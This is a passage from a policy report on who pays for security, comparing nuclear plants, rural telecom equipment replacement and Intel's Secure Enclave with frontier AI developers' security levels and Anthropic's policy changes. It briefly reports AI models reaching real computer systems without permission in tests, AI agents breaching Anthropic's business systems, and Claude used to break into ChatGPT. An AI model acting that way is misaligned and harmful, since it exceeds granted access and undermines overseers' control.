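A leading AI developer is in the first position, but some of its suppliers could be in the second. A specialist maker of cooling parts with many customers might refuse the draft SL5 standard's terms for suppliers, as some aerospace suppliers refused CMMC's. The developer would then have to find another supplier.

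### Who pays

Pentagon officials expected the department to pay for much of CMMC through higher contract prices. A programme official said in March 2025 that contractors could include the cost in their rates and would "pass it on to the government", according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). Her office was preparing managers for more expensive programmes.

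However, the Pentagon declined industry's request to state in the rule that the costs of reassessment were reimbursable. As with classified work, contractors can probably recover the money under contracts that repay costs, but they have to include it in their bids for fixed-price contracts. No published figures show how much suppliers have recovered under either type of contract.

When suppliers have to pay matters as much as the share of the cost they finally bear. A company bidding for its first defence contract has to pay for the controls and the assessment before it earns anything, while an established contractor may have already recovered those costs. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that can help smaller firms prepare, and CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans that suppliers would repay through their contract prices.

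Outside checks make it easier for suppliers to pass on the cost of security controls, because every bidder then has to pay it. If bidders certify their own compliance, a company that has paid for the controls can lose to a cheaper rival that only claims to have them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of other industries, also lists verification and enforcement among the essentials of a working security regime.

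## Nuclear plants, telephone networks and Intel: three ways of paying for security

Suppliers covered by CMMC could try to charge the Pentagon for their security because it was also their customer. A company whose customers care little about national security has to find the money elsewhere, and the US government has handled this in several ways. It ordered nuclear power companies to defend their plants and left them to recover the cost from electricity sales. It told small telephone carriers to remove Chinese equipment and promised to repay them. It also awarded Intel about $3 billion to make military chips securely, then took shares in the company in return for the money.

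### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

Sabotage at a nuclear plant could spread radiation far beyond the site, so an owner that weighed only its own losses would probably spend too little on guards. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and found that government agencies and industry bodies set them up because they believed the market alone would not produce adequate protection.

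The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, writes a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. PSPA's *Nuclear Power Plant Security*, a public summary, describes a trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly helped by an insider and equipped with vehicle bombs for use on land or water. The NRC does not publish the details, such as the number of attackers.

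After September 2001 the NRC assumed a stronger attacker. The hijackers' original plan included nuclear plants as targets, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), although officials knew of no current plot against one. In February 2002 the NRC ordered immediate improvements. The measures the NRC lists from this period include more patrols, extra barriers, stricter access controls and vehicle checks farther from the reactor. In April 2003 it ordered plants to prepare for a larger, better-armed force and gave them until October 2004.

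Congress then required the NRC to define the threat in a regulation. The 2005 energy law listed 12 factors for it to consider, including coordinated teams of attackers, suicide attacks and aircraft. The rule, issued in 2007, added cyberattacks but left out attacks from the air, which the NRC considered a job for airport security and the military.

Operators had some influence over the description of the attacker. GAO found that NRC staff removed certain weapons from the proposed threat after the industry objected. The staff may have had good reasons, but GAO thought the process made it look as though the industry had helped decide how strong an attacker it had to plan for.

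### Guards and mock attacks

Guards account for much of the ongoing cost. *Nuclear Plant Security on the 15th Anniversary of 9/11*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, describes a full guard force as five shifts of a few dozen people each. A plant with 30 guards on each shift would employ 150. If each cost $100,000 a year in pay, benefits and training, the plant would spend $15 million a year on guards.

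Most industry-wide figures come from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Doug Walters, one of its officials, wrote in 2010 that operators had spent $2 billion since September 2001 and added about 5,000 security officers. The United States had about 65 plant sites at the time, so this was an average of roughly $31 million and 77 added officers per site.

The two numbers are hard to reconcile, because 5,000 officers at $100,000 each would cost $500 million a year and use up the $2 billion in four years. Either operators hired most of them late in the period or the total leaves out part of the payroll. In an earlier statement published by SecurityInfoWatch, the industry said it had spent more than $1 billion on staff and equipment since 2001, on top of hundreds of millions before then.

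The NRC tests the guards by staging mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, at each plant at least once every three years. A trained team studies the site, then tries to reach a set of equipment whose destruction would damage the reactor core. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers that register hits. If the attackers succeed, the operator must add temporary protection before the inspectors leave.

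The exercises are more demanding than a CMMC assessment, in which nobody tries to break in, but they have weaknesses. Operators know the date in advance, partly because they need a second guard force to protect the plant during the exercise. For some years, the company that supplied the mock attackers also employed the guards at many plants.

Operators have tried to loosen the testing. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted changes that the Union thought would make the exercises less effective. Even William Ostendorff, a former commissioner who generally sympathised with the industry's position, did not support ending the NRC's inspections.

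### Enemies of the United States

Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.13, set out in NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, an applicant for a reactor licence need not provide "design features or other measures" specifically against attacks by an enemy of the country. The exemption covers sabotage as well as open attack, and the enemy may be "a foreign government or other person". The exemption also applies to the newer types of reactor licence and design approval.

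The rule dates from 1967. Florida Power & Light wanted to build reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami, and a local lawyer named Paul Siegel argued that the company should have to protect them against an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused and wrote its reasoning into a general rule. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

The Atomic Energy Commission argued that hostile foreign powers endanger the whole nation, which already pays for armed forces and intelligence services to deal with them. It also thought that a private company could not realistically predict a foreign military's attack or design a building to withstand it. Judging whether a design was good enough would have meant discussing military secrets at a licensing hearing.

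These reasons are strong for missiles and bombers, which an electricity company has neither the legal authority nor the equipment to shoot down. They are weaker for sabotage, because a foreign agent with a forged pass looks much like any other intruder, and the same guards and locks could stop both. The plant's operator may also be unable to tell who is behind a cyberattack.

After 2001 the words "or other person" raised the question of whether a terrorist group counted as an enemy. The NRC still required operators to defend against terrorists. It described the design basis threat as the largest threat a private security force could reasonably be expected to defeat, so the attackers' strength mattered more than their nationality. By that reasoning, the government would be responsible for defending against most of what RAND assumes at SL5.

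Critics have long worried about attacks that are too strong for the guards but that the government has not specifically prepared to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) explains that the NRC's security requirements apply within each site's boundaries. Exempting a company from defending against a state therefore protects the public only if some agency accepts the job and has the means to do it.

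### Who paid for the guards

In states that regulate electricity prices, customers paid. A utility asks the state's commission to approve its expenses, and the commission sets a price that covers those it considers reasonable. The utility also earns a return on money it invests in fences, towers and alarms, so the improvements may cost its shareholders nothing. Three days after the September 2001 attacks, federal energy regulators announced that they would let companies recover prudent security spending through the interstate rates the regulators controlled.

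In competitive markets, the owner usually bore more of the cost. A 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90% of the time generates about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so guards costing $15 million a year add about $1.90 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. The market price depends on the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, which is often a gas plant with no comparable guard force, so the nuclear plant's owner could not simply add the $1.90 to its price.

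Small plants suffered most because the number of guards depends more on the layout of the site than on its output. A plant half the size might need nearly as many, which would almost double the security cost per megawatt-hour. When cheap gas pushed electricity prices down after 2008, several nuclear plants in competitive markets closed. Guards were only one of their fixed expenses, so security was at most a contributing cause. From 2016, New York, Illinois and other states subsidised plants that might otherwise have shut, and Congress added a federal tax credit in 2022. Electricity customers and taxpayers thus took on some of the expense that competition had left with the owners.

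### Removing Huawei and ZTE from small networks

American officials feared that China could use equipment made by Huawei and ZTE to spy on telephone networks or shut them down. The largest American carriers had mostly avoided these suppliers, but many small rural ones had bought from them because their equipment was cheap. The rural carriers had broken no rule by buying it, and replacing it would make little noticeable difference to their customers.

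Congress therefore set up a programme to repay carriers for removing, replacing and destroying the equipment, under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, signed in March 2020. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the networks, runs the programme. Carriers with up to ten million customers could apply.

Companies that expect to be reimbursed have little reason to economise, so the FCC checks what it is paying for. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), reviewers compare each claim with a catalogue of typical prices and examine the invoices. They also compare the new equipment's capabilities with those of the old, which makes it harder for a carrier to upgrade its network at public expense. Carriers had filed 57,743 claims by the end of May 2026, and reviews took about two weeks on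 average. The FCC judged less than 0.1% of payments improper.

Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020, but the FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, leaving a gap of $3.08 billion. Carriers with two million or fewer customers had priority, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*, the FCC could at first allocate only about 39.5% of approved costs. A carrier with $40 million in approved costs could count on $15.8 million and had to find the other $24.2 million itself. Level 3, a larger network operator, initially got nothing.

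### What the shortage did to compliance

A carrier cannot safely replace 39.5% of a network. If it removed the old equipment before it could afford all the replacements, some customers would lose service. If it left some of the old equipment in place, the security risk would remain. Many carriers started work but could not commit to finishing.

By January 2024, nearly four years after the law, only five participants had finished. That May the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, told Congress that almost 40% of the carriers could not complete the work without more money, according to the news site techyes. She warned that several might have to close, which could leave some areas without service. Carriers nominally had a year from their first payment to finish, but the law lets the FCC extend the deadline when a carrier cannot meet it through no fault of its own.

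In December 2024, four years after the first appropriation, Congress authorised the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC borrowed it from the Treasury in March 2025, raised the priority carriers' allocations to 100% of their original estimates, and set a new deadline of 8 May 2026 for most of those carriers. Level 3 received less than 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027.

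Most carriers missed the new deadline as well. By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified that all the equipment was gone for 53 of the 126 priority applications (42%). The FCC had given most of the others limited extensions, though it had refused two requests in March for lack of evidence.

Carriers faced obstacles besides a lack of money. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, less than Congress had originally provided. Carriers file claims after doing the work, so the total understates what they had committed to spend. But 35% of the carriers that reported in the latest round had trouble obtaining replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others were short of workers, had lost time to bad weather or were waiting for permits.

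The original shortage probably made some of these problems worse. Carriers that could have ordered equipment in 2022 had to compete for it in 2025 and 2026, often at higher prices. Some reported that prices had risen since they filed their estimates. The top-up covers only the estimates first approved, so a carrier whose costs have risen could still have to pay part of the bill.

In June 2026 the FCC auctioned radio frequency licences for $3.572 billion and used the proceeds to repay the Treasury loan. Taxpayers still bore the cost, because the buyers received valuable licences in return and the money could otherwise have gone to the Treasury.

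### Intel's Secure Enclave award

The US military wants advanced chips that no adversary has tampered with, but it buys too few to justify its own modern factory, which can cost more than $20 billion. It can instead pay a commercial manufacturer to reserve protected production for the government. In September 2024, Intel announced an award of up to $3 billion to do this under a programme called Secure Enclave (Intel, 2024). The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

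Intel also had a larger award under the same law for its commercial factories. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that the total promised was up to $11 billion. Intel had received about $2.2 billion of this by March 2025, when the Trump administration froze the remaining payments to seek new terms.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department offered to release the money in exchange for about a tenth of Intel. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes documents from a shareholder's lawsuit. According to Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce lawyer warned the company's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes record that the directors found the terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

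The shareholder, Richard Paisner, says the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act permits the arrangement. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

### How the grant became shares

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, divides the $8.87 billion into two parts. The government agreed to release $5.7 billion for the commercial factories quickly, in return for 274.6 million shares. The remaining $3.17 billion was for the Secure Enclave programme. Intel set aside another 158.7 million shares in escrow, and the government receives one of them for every $20 it pays Intel under that programme.

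The government cannot use its stake to run Intel. The company announced that the government would have no board seat and no special right to information, and would vote with the directors on most matters. The government also received warrants to buy about another 5% of the company at $20 a share. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51%. This condition makes it more expensive for Intel to sell off its factories.

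In exchange, the government gave up some of its earlier protection. Intel no longer has to share profits linked to the first $2.2 billion, and the government can no longer reclaim that money under the original terms. The deal also released Intel from its other obligations under the commercial award, as far as the law allows. Intel's Secure Enclave obligations remain, so it still has to produce the chips.

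### What the public got

By late June 2026, almost two years after the award, Intel had received about a tenth of the Secure Enclave money. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that 143 million of the 158.7 million shares were still in escrow. The other 15.7 million, at $20 a share, correspond to about $315 million in government payments. Intel receives the money for work it performs, so the slow pace means that little public money is at risk, but it also suggests that most of the work still lies ahead. Neither Intel nor the government has published enough about the programme to show how many secure chips it has produced.

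The shares have done much better. The government's 433.3 million shares cost an average of $20.47 each. In *Trump's Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*, Price and Liedtke (2025) calculated the paper profit when the deal was announced. By late November 2026 the price was $57.40, and TechSpot valued the whole stake, including shares still in escrow, at close to $25 billion. Without the 143 million shares that were in escrow in June, the stake would be worth about $16.7 billion, and the government would have paid about $6 billion for it.

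Intel's other shareholders supplied much of that gain. The new shares reduced their stake in the company, and Intel has to hand over the rest at $20 each, far below the market price. Intel recorded a $13.6 billion loss on the escrowed shares in the first half of 2026. It did not pay this in cash, and part of the loss will reverse if the share price stays below its June level.

The terms also give Intel a weak financial incentive to finish the work. If it never earns some of the Secure Enclave payments, the government gets half the corresponding shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half. At a market price of $57.40, for every two escrowed shares, Intel receives $40 and gives up stock worth $114.80 if it does the work, a net loss of $74.80. If it doesn't do the work, it receives nothing but gives up only one share, a loss of $57.40. Whenever the share price is above $40, existing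 shareholders do better if the payments never come, even before counting the cost of the work.

Intel has other reasons to deliver, including its contract, its reputation and its hope of future government business. The terms also worked when Intel signed them, because its shares then traded at about $25. But a plain payment for finished chips would not have become less attractive to Intel as its share price rose.

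The deal may also make companies more cautious about accepting government money for security. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Laura Taylor-Kale (2026), a former head of industrial policy at the Pentagon, counts about 30 government deals with companies and welcomes the lawsuit as a check on the administration's loose reading of the law. Intel warned investors that other agencies might seek to turn its existing grants into shares, and that government ownership could bring extra regulation abroad, where Intel made 76% of its sales in 2024.

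### How the cases compare

| | Nuclear plants | Small telephone carriers | Intel's Secure Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion from 2001 to 2010, by the industry's count | $4.98 billion approved | Up to $3.17 billion |
| Speed | About 18 months to prepare for the stronger attacker set in 2003 | 42% of priority applications finished six years after the law | A tenth of the money paid after almost two years |
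| Compliance | A condition of the licence, tested by mock attacks | Extended deadlines; inspections and repayment of funds for violations | Payment depends on performance |
| Who paid | Customers in regulated markets; mostly owners in competitive ones | Taxpayers, with some costs left to carriers | Taxpayers, who received shares at other shareholders' expense |

Nuclear operators moved fastest, partly because the NRC could close a plant that refused and partly because a working plant earns enough to hire guards immediately. Their task was also easier, since an operator can recruit and train 77 officers in 18 months, while a rural carrier has to replace equipment on towers spread over hundreds of miles and keep its service running. The difference in speed is therefore only weak evidence of which way of paying works better.

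The carriers' experience is stronger evidence about the effect of funding, because Congress changed the funding while the equipment and the rules stayed much the same. Only five participants had finished by January 2024, when the programme was still short of money. By June 2026, carriers had completed 53 applications. Some of that increase would have come with time anyway. But the shortage gave carriers a legitimate reason to wait, and the FCC could hardly punish them for not doing work that Congress had promised to fund but had not funded.

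Nuclear operators could not use that excuse, because nobody had promised to repay them. They had more reason to argue about how strong an attacker they should have to defend against, and GAO's findings suggest they had some success. Carriers that expect full repayment have less reason to resist a demanding standard but more reason to ask for expensive equipment, so the FCC needs staff to check tens of thousands of claims.

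In all three cases, the government spared private companies most of the cost of protection against foreign states. Nuclear operators pay for guards against terrorists and saboteurs but are exempt from defending against enemy attack. Congress eventually covered the approved costs of most carriers that had to remove Chinese equipment. Intel had a federal award before it took on secure production for the military.

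## What AI developers have done without being forced

The US government has neither ordered AI developers to withstand foreign intelligence services nor offered to pay them to do so. Developers have still tightened their security and made written promises about it. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have reached roughly SL3, which should stop most criminals but not the routine operations of a leading state.

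### How secure OpenAI and Anthropic are

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

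Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider cannot see many of the controls that matter at this level, such as software that lets staff use a model's weights without copying them. RAND may have missed some controls or given credit for others that work badly, so its assessments can't show whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below SL3.

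They are more convincing on the larger point that Anthropic is not ready for state attackers, because the company agrees. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic designed its protections for criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with states that combine several zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about).

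Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. That claim is much weaker evidence than its admission about itself, because Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' systems and looks better if nobody else does more.

The gap between SL3 and SL4 is serious because leading states routinely mount SL4-level operations, so a state could try to steal a model without making the AI developer one of its few top priorities.

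Maintaining the same level of security also takes more work each year. Anthropic rents computers from more and more providers, some less secure than others. Better models also help attackers as well as defenders. In September 2026, participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT, as Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Anthropic expects its weights to become a more attractive target as it closes the easier ways of using its models without safeguards.

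### What Anthropic promised and later changed

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. They did not say how much they would invest or which attackers they meant to stop.

Anthropic was more specific that September, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set stronger safeguards for more capable models through AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's levels. At ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to stop thieves without state backing and to make theft expensive for state-backed thieves. It has revised the policy many times since.

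| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Removed protection against distillation from the ASL-2 security standard, and described ASL-3 by results rather than specific measures | More freedom to choose its controls |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below | Less advance notice of what would trigger stricter safeguards |
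| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard | A narrower promise |
| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry | No unconditional promise to meet the higher standard |
| July 2026 | Limited fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Tighter control of sensitive information |

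The May 2025 change attracted attention because it took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, argued that the new exclusion could cover much of Anthropic's technical staff, since it seemed to include anyone with access to the systems that process the weights.

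Anthropic explained that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger of many people using an unguarded model to make weapons. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is reasonable for weapons, but it doesn't cover a foreign government that wants the model for itself and would need only one employee to steal it.

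In February 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change. It had previously promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

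The recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model: those that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Even these more ambitious recommendations are one level below SL5. The required level also depends on which other developers have signed up. If every leading developer accepted credible outside supervision, they would not need to treat one another as likely thieves.

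On its own, Anthropic promises to finish research projects on unusually strong security, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour, but it does not promise to reach SL4. This gap already matters because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

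An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would commit Anthropic to do more. If Anthropic clearly had the lead in developing such a model, it would delay development if necessary until it could make a strong case that the risks were contained. If all its competitors had strong safeguards, it would match them, delaying if necessary. If one competitor introduced a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it would make a significant effort to do so but would not necessarily delay anything.

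None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if it is in a close race with developers whose security is weak. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that leaves the decision to its management.

The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's defence is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace of development. Both can be right, because Anthropic should not have made a promise it could not sensibly keep, but job applicants and policymakers may have treated that promise as firm.

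### What other developers promise

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. It had reached much the same position a year before Anthropic did, though it had fewer earlier commitments to retract.

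In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required strong security controls for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. For models with "Critical" capability, the next step up, it said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework does not use RAND's levels.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but safeguards only slightly stronger than those of a company with poor security would not keep out a foreign state.

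In its February 2025 framework, Meta openly made security depend partly on cost. For a model with critical risks, it promised to stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect the model from theft as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta has also published the weights of many of its Llama models, so people can get them without theft.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set itself a lower target in its 2025 risk framework, which was to prevent theft by motivated attackers who were not working for a state. That roughly matches what Anthropic's ASL-3 covers in practice.

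The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives away the weights of its main models, so its valuable secrets are its methods and its staff's knowledge. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company held their passports. It is unclear how much of this was the company's own choice. An American developer could not lawfully do the same, which is one reason a Chinese competitor might be able to protect research ideas more cheaply.

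### What developers have done in practice

OpenAI tightened access to its work during 2025. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had sped up this effort after DeepSeek released a competitive model in January, which OpenAI suspected had been trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. Staff could discuss certain projects only with colleagues who had also been given access to them. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no internet connection, installed fingerprint readers at the entrances to some rooms, and blocked outgoing connections unless someone had approved them.

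According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), by November 2026 one AI developer had walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what it calls tented spaces. It had also hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security since August 2025 had been Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

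These companies had a practical reason to act. In its securities filing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its employees. Former intelligence officers know how these tactics work, though hiring a few does not give a company the government's files or investigative powers.

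In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. The ten described in its August 2026 report include limits on how fast data can leave, a requirement that two people approve access to the weights, and a rule that computers may run only approved programs. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without showing which six, as ai.rud.is notes. The company has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions also prevent customers and rivals from judging how strong the protection is.

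Some of these controls resemble parts of the draft SL5 standard. But Anthropic applies them to networks that have internet access and that staff can still use for ordinary work, whereas the draft would put the whole operation behind an air gap.

Anthropic has begun to test what an air gap would cost. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, originally set a deadline of 15 May 2026 for the first phase of this work. On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could concentrate on many smaller improvements to its existing security. It also reported that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

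In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and run real types of work on them to measure the loss of productivity. The debate about SL5 has lacked this measurement, but Anthropic has not published the results. It prioritized other work over matching physical security, so the tests would not show how researchers cope with windowless rooms or escorts. Anthropic did plan to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon. Its experience so far fits RAND's view that inference is easier to isolate than research.

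### Breaches and an arrest

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology, as attacksurfaceai notes in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Researchers discuss their methods in messages, so the hacker could learn something valuable without needing the model weights.

In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but took no weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and closed the route on the day it confirmed the problem. But Anthropic learned of the intrusion from an outsider's tip, so its own monitoring had apparently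 missed it.

In October, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software and had reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-reporting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

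Outside suppliers were the weak point in both cases. In July, Anthropic also reported that its models had reached real computer systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. Failing to contain models is a different problem from theft, but tighter control of network connections would help with both. Anthropic later set requirements for partners that test unreleased models with their safeguards against hacking switched off.

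On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, fingerprint readers and turnstiles would not have helped much, because employees are allowed in the building. The draft SL5 standard's device ban and two-person rule would have made hiding the device harder.

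None of these incidents shows that a state has stolen a leading developer's weights. That isn't very reassuring, because a skilled intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and Anthropic needed outside help to notice contractors with far fewer resources.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The delay would last at least six weeks and give staff time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developer intends). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

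Anthropic gave up six weeks partly for security, the clearest case of a leading developer doing so. It did not say how much of that time security needed, and it continued smaller-scale research throughout. As a separate experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This is probably because researchers can use the time to find better methods, which make the eventual model stronger or quicker to train. The estimate depends on the assumptions in the group's own model of AI progress.

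It also doesn't measure the commercial cost. If Anthropic released its next model six weeks late, it could lose six weeks of extra sales even if its research had hardly slowed. The company has not published an estimate of that loss.

If the forecasters are right, the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept the much larger slowdown that SL5 could cause. It does suggest that a developer can do some security work cheaply by timing it well. Before pretraining starts, engineers can change the network without interrupting a run that occupies thousands of chips.

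### Staff and spending

Developers publish very little about what they spend on security. The most useful figure comes from Anthropic, which said in its October 2024 policy that it expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. For a company with 5,000 employees, that would be 250 to 500 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $125 million to $250 million a year.

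The figure was a forecast rather than a count, and it included people who would presumably have done some of the same work anyway. It also covered a standard well below SL5. Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether its security staff has grown as fast as the company.

OpenAI has published what it pays for one small part of its security, rewards for people who report flaws. In March 2025 it raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000. That may attract honest researchers, but it is a tenth of what RAND assumes a criminal syndicate can spend on one operation.

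Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the dangers that developers describe and the amount they spend on cybersecurity. According to Faisal, she told the Financial Times that they could do much more and that the government should require it. Nobody can check how large the mismatch is without published budgets. The companies could answer her by releasing their total cybersecurity spending, and an attacker would learn very little from it.

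### Do the promises stop where they would cost speed?

AI developers have some strong reasons of their own to improve security. A stolen model could help a competitor, and a serious breach could drive away business customers. OpenAI tightened its security within months of DeepSeek's success. Google made an expensive change much earlier, though no law required it. After hackers in China broke into its systems in 2009, it redesigned its internal network so that staff had to prove who they were to use any service, even inside the office.

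Google made that change after it noticed an attack. A developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen, and a state that quietly used them for hacking would harm other people more than the developer. Self-interest therefore explains protection against competitors and criminals better than it explains protection against states.

Developers have also tended to adopt measures that researchers will tolerate. A second person's approval takes minutes, and a limit on outgoing data hardly affects someone who works inside the company's cloud. Developers have not moved their researchers onto an air-gapped network or into SCIF-standard offices, either of which would slow their work every day.

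Some of this has an innocent explanation. Anthropic argues that attackers look for the weakest point, so fixing many ordinary flaws may protect a model better at first than an elaborate air gap would. RAND's 2024 report also found SL5 impossible at the time, and suitable chips still do not exist, so a company that has not reached SL5 in 2026 may be unable to.

The written promises are harder to explain this way, because they make exceptions for competition and cost as well as technical difficulty. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all left themselves room to do less if others did less. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi argues that the companies should have to meet a much higher bar before loosening their rules, especially when an approaching event puts them under pressure. He still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made good decisions about which models to release.

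The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's timetable. In its October roadmap, the company aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but did not claim that these would bring it to SL4. In November 2026, it announced that it had crossed the threshold at which it thinks developers probably need SL4. By its own recommendation, its security will be inadequate for at least seven months while it trains a more capable model.

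## Adding up the cost for one developer

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public, so we can now estimate what SL5 would cost a company of its size. The estimate below is our own, for an imagined developer, and many of its inputs are assumptions. In the middle case, securing all of the developer's research would cost about $5.1 billion a year, or 8.5% of its spending, while securing only a small core would cost about $1.5 billion.

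### The imagined company

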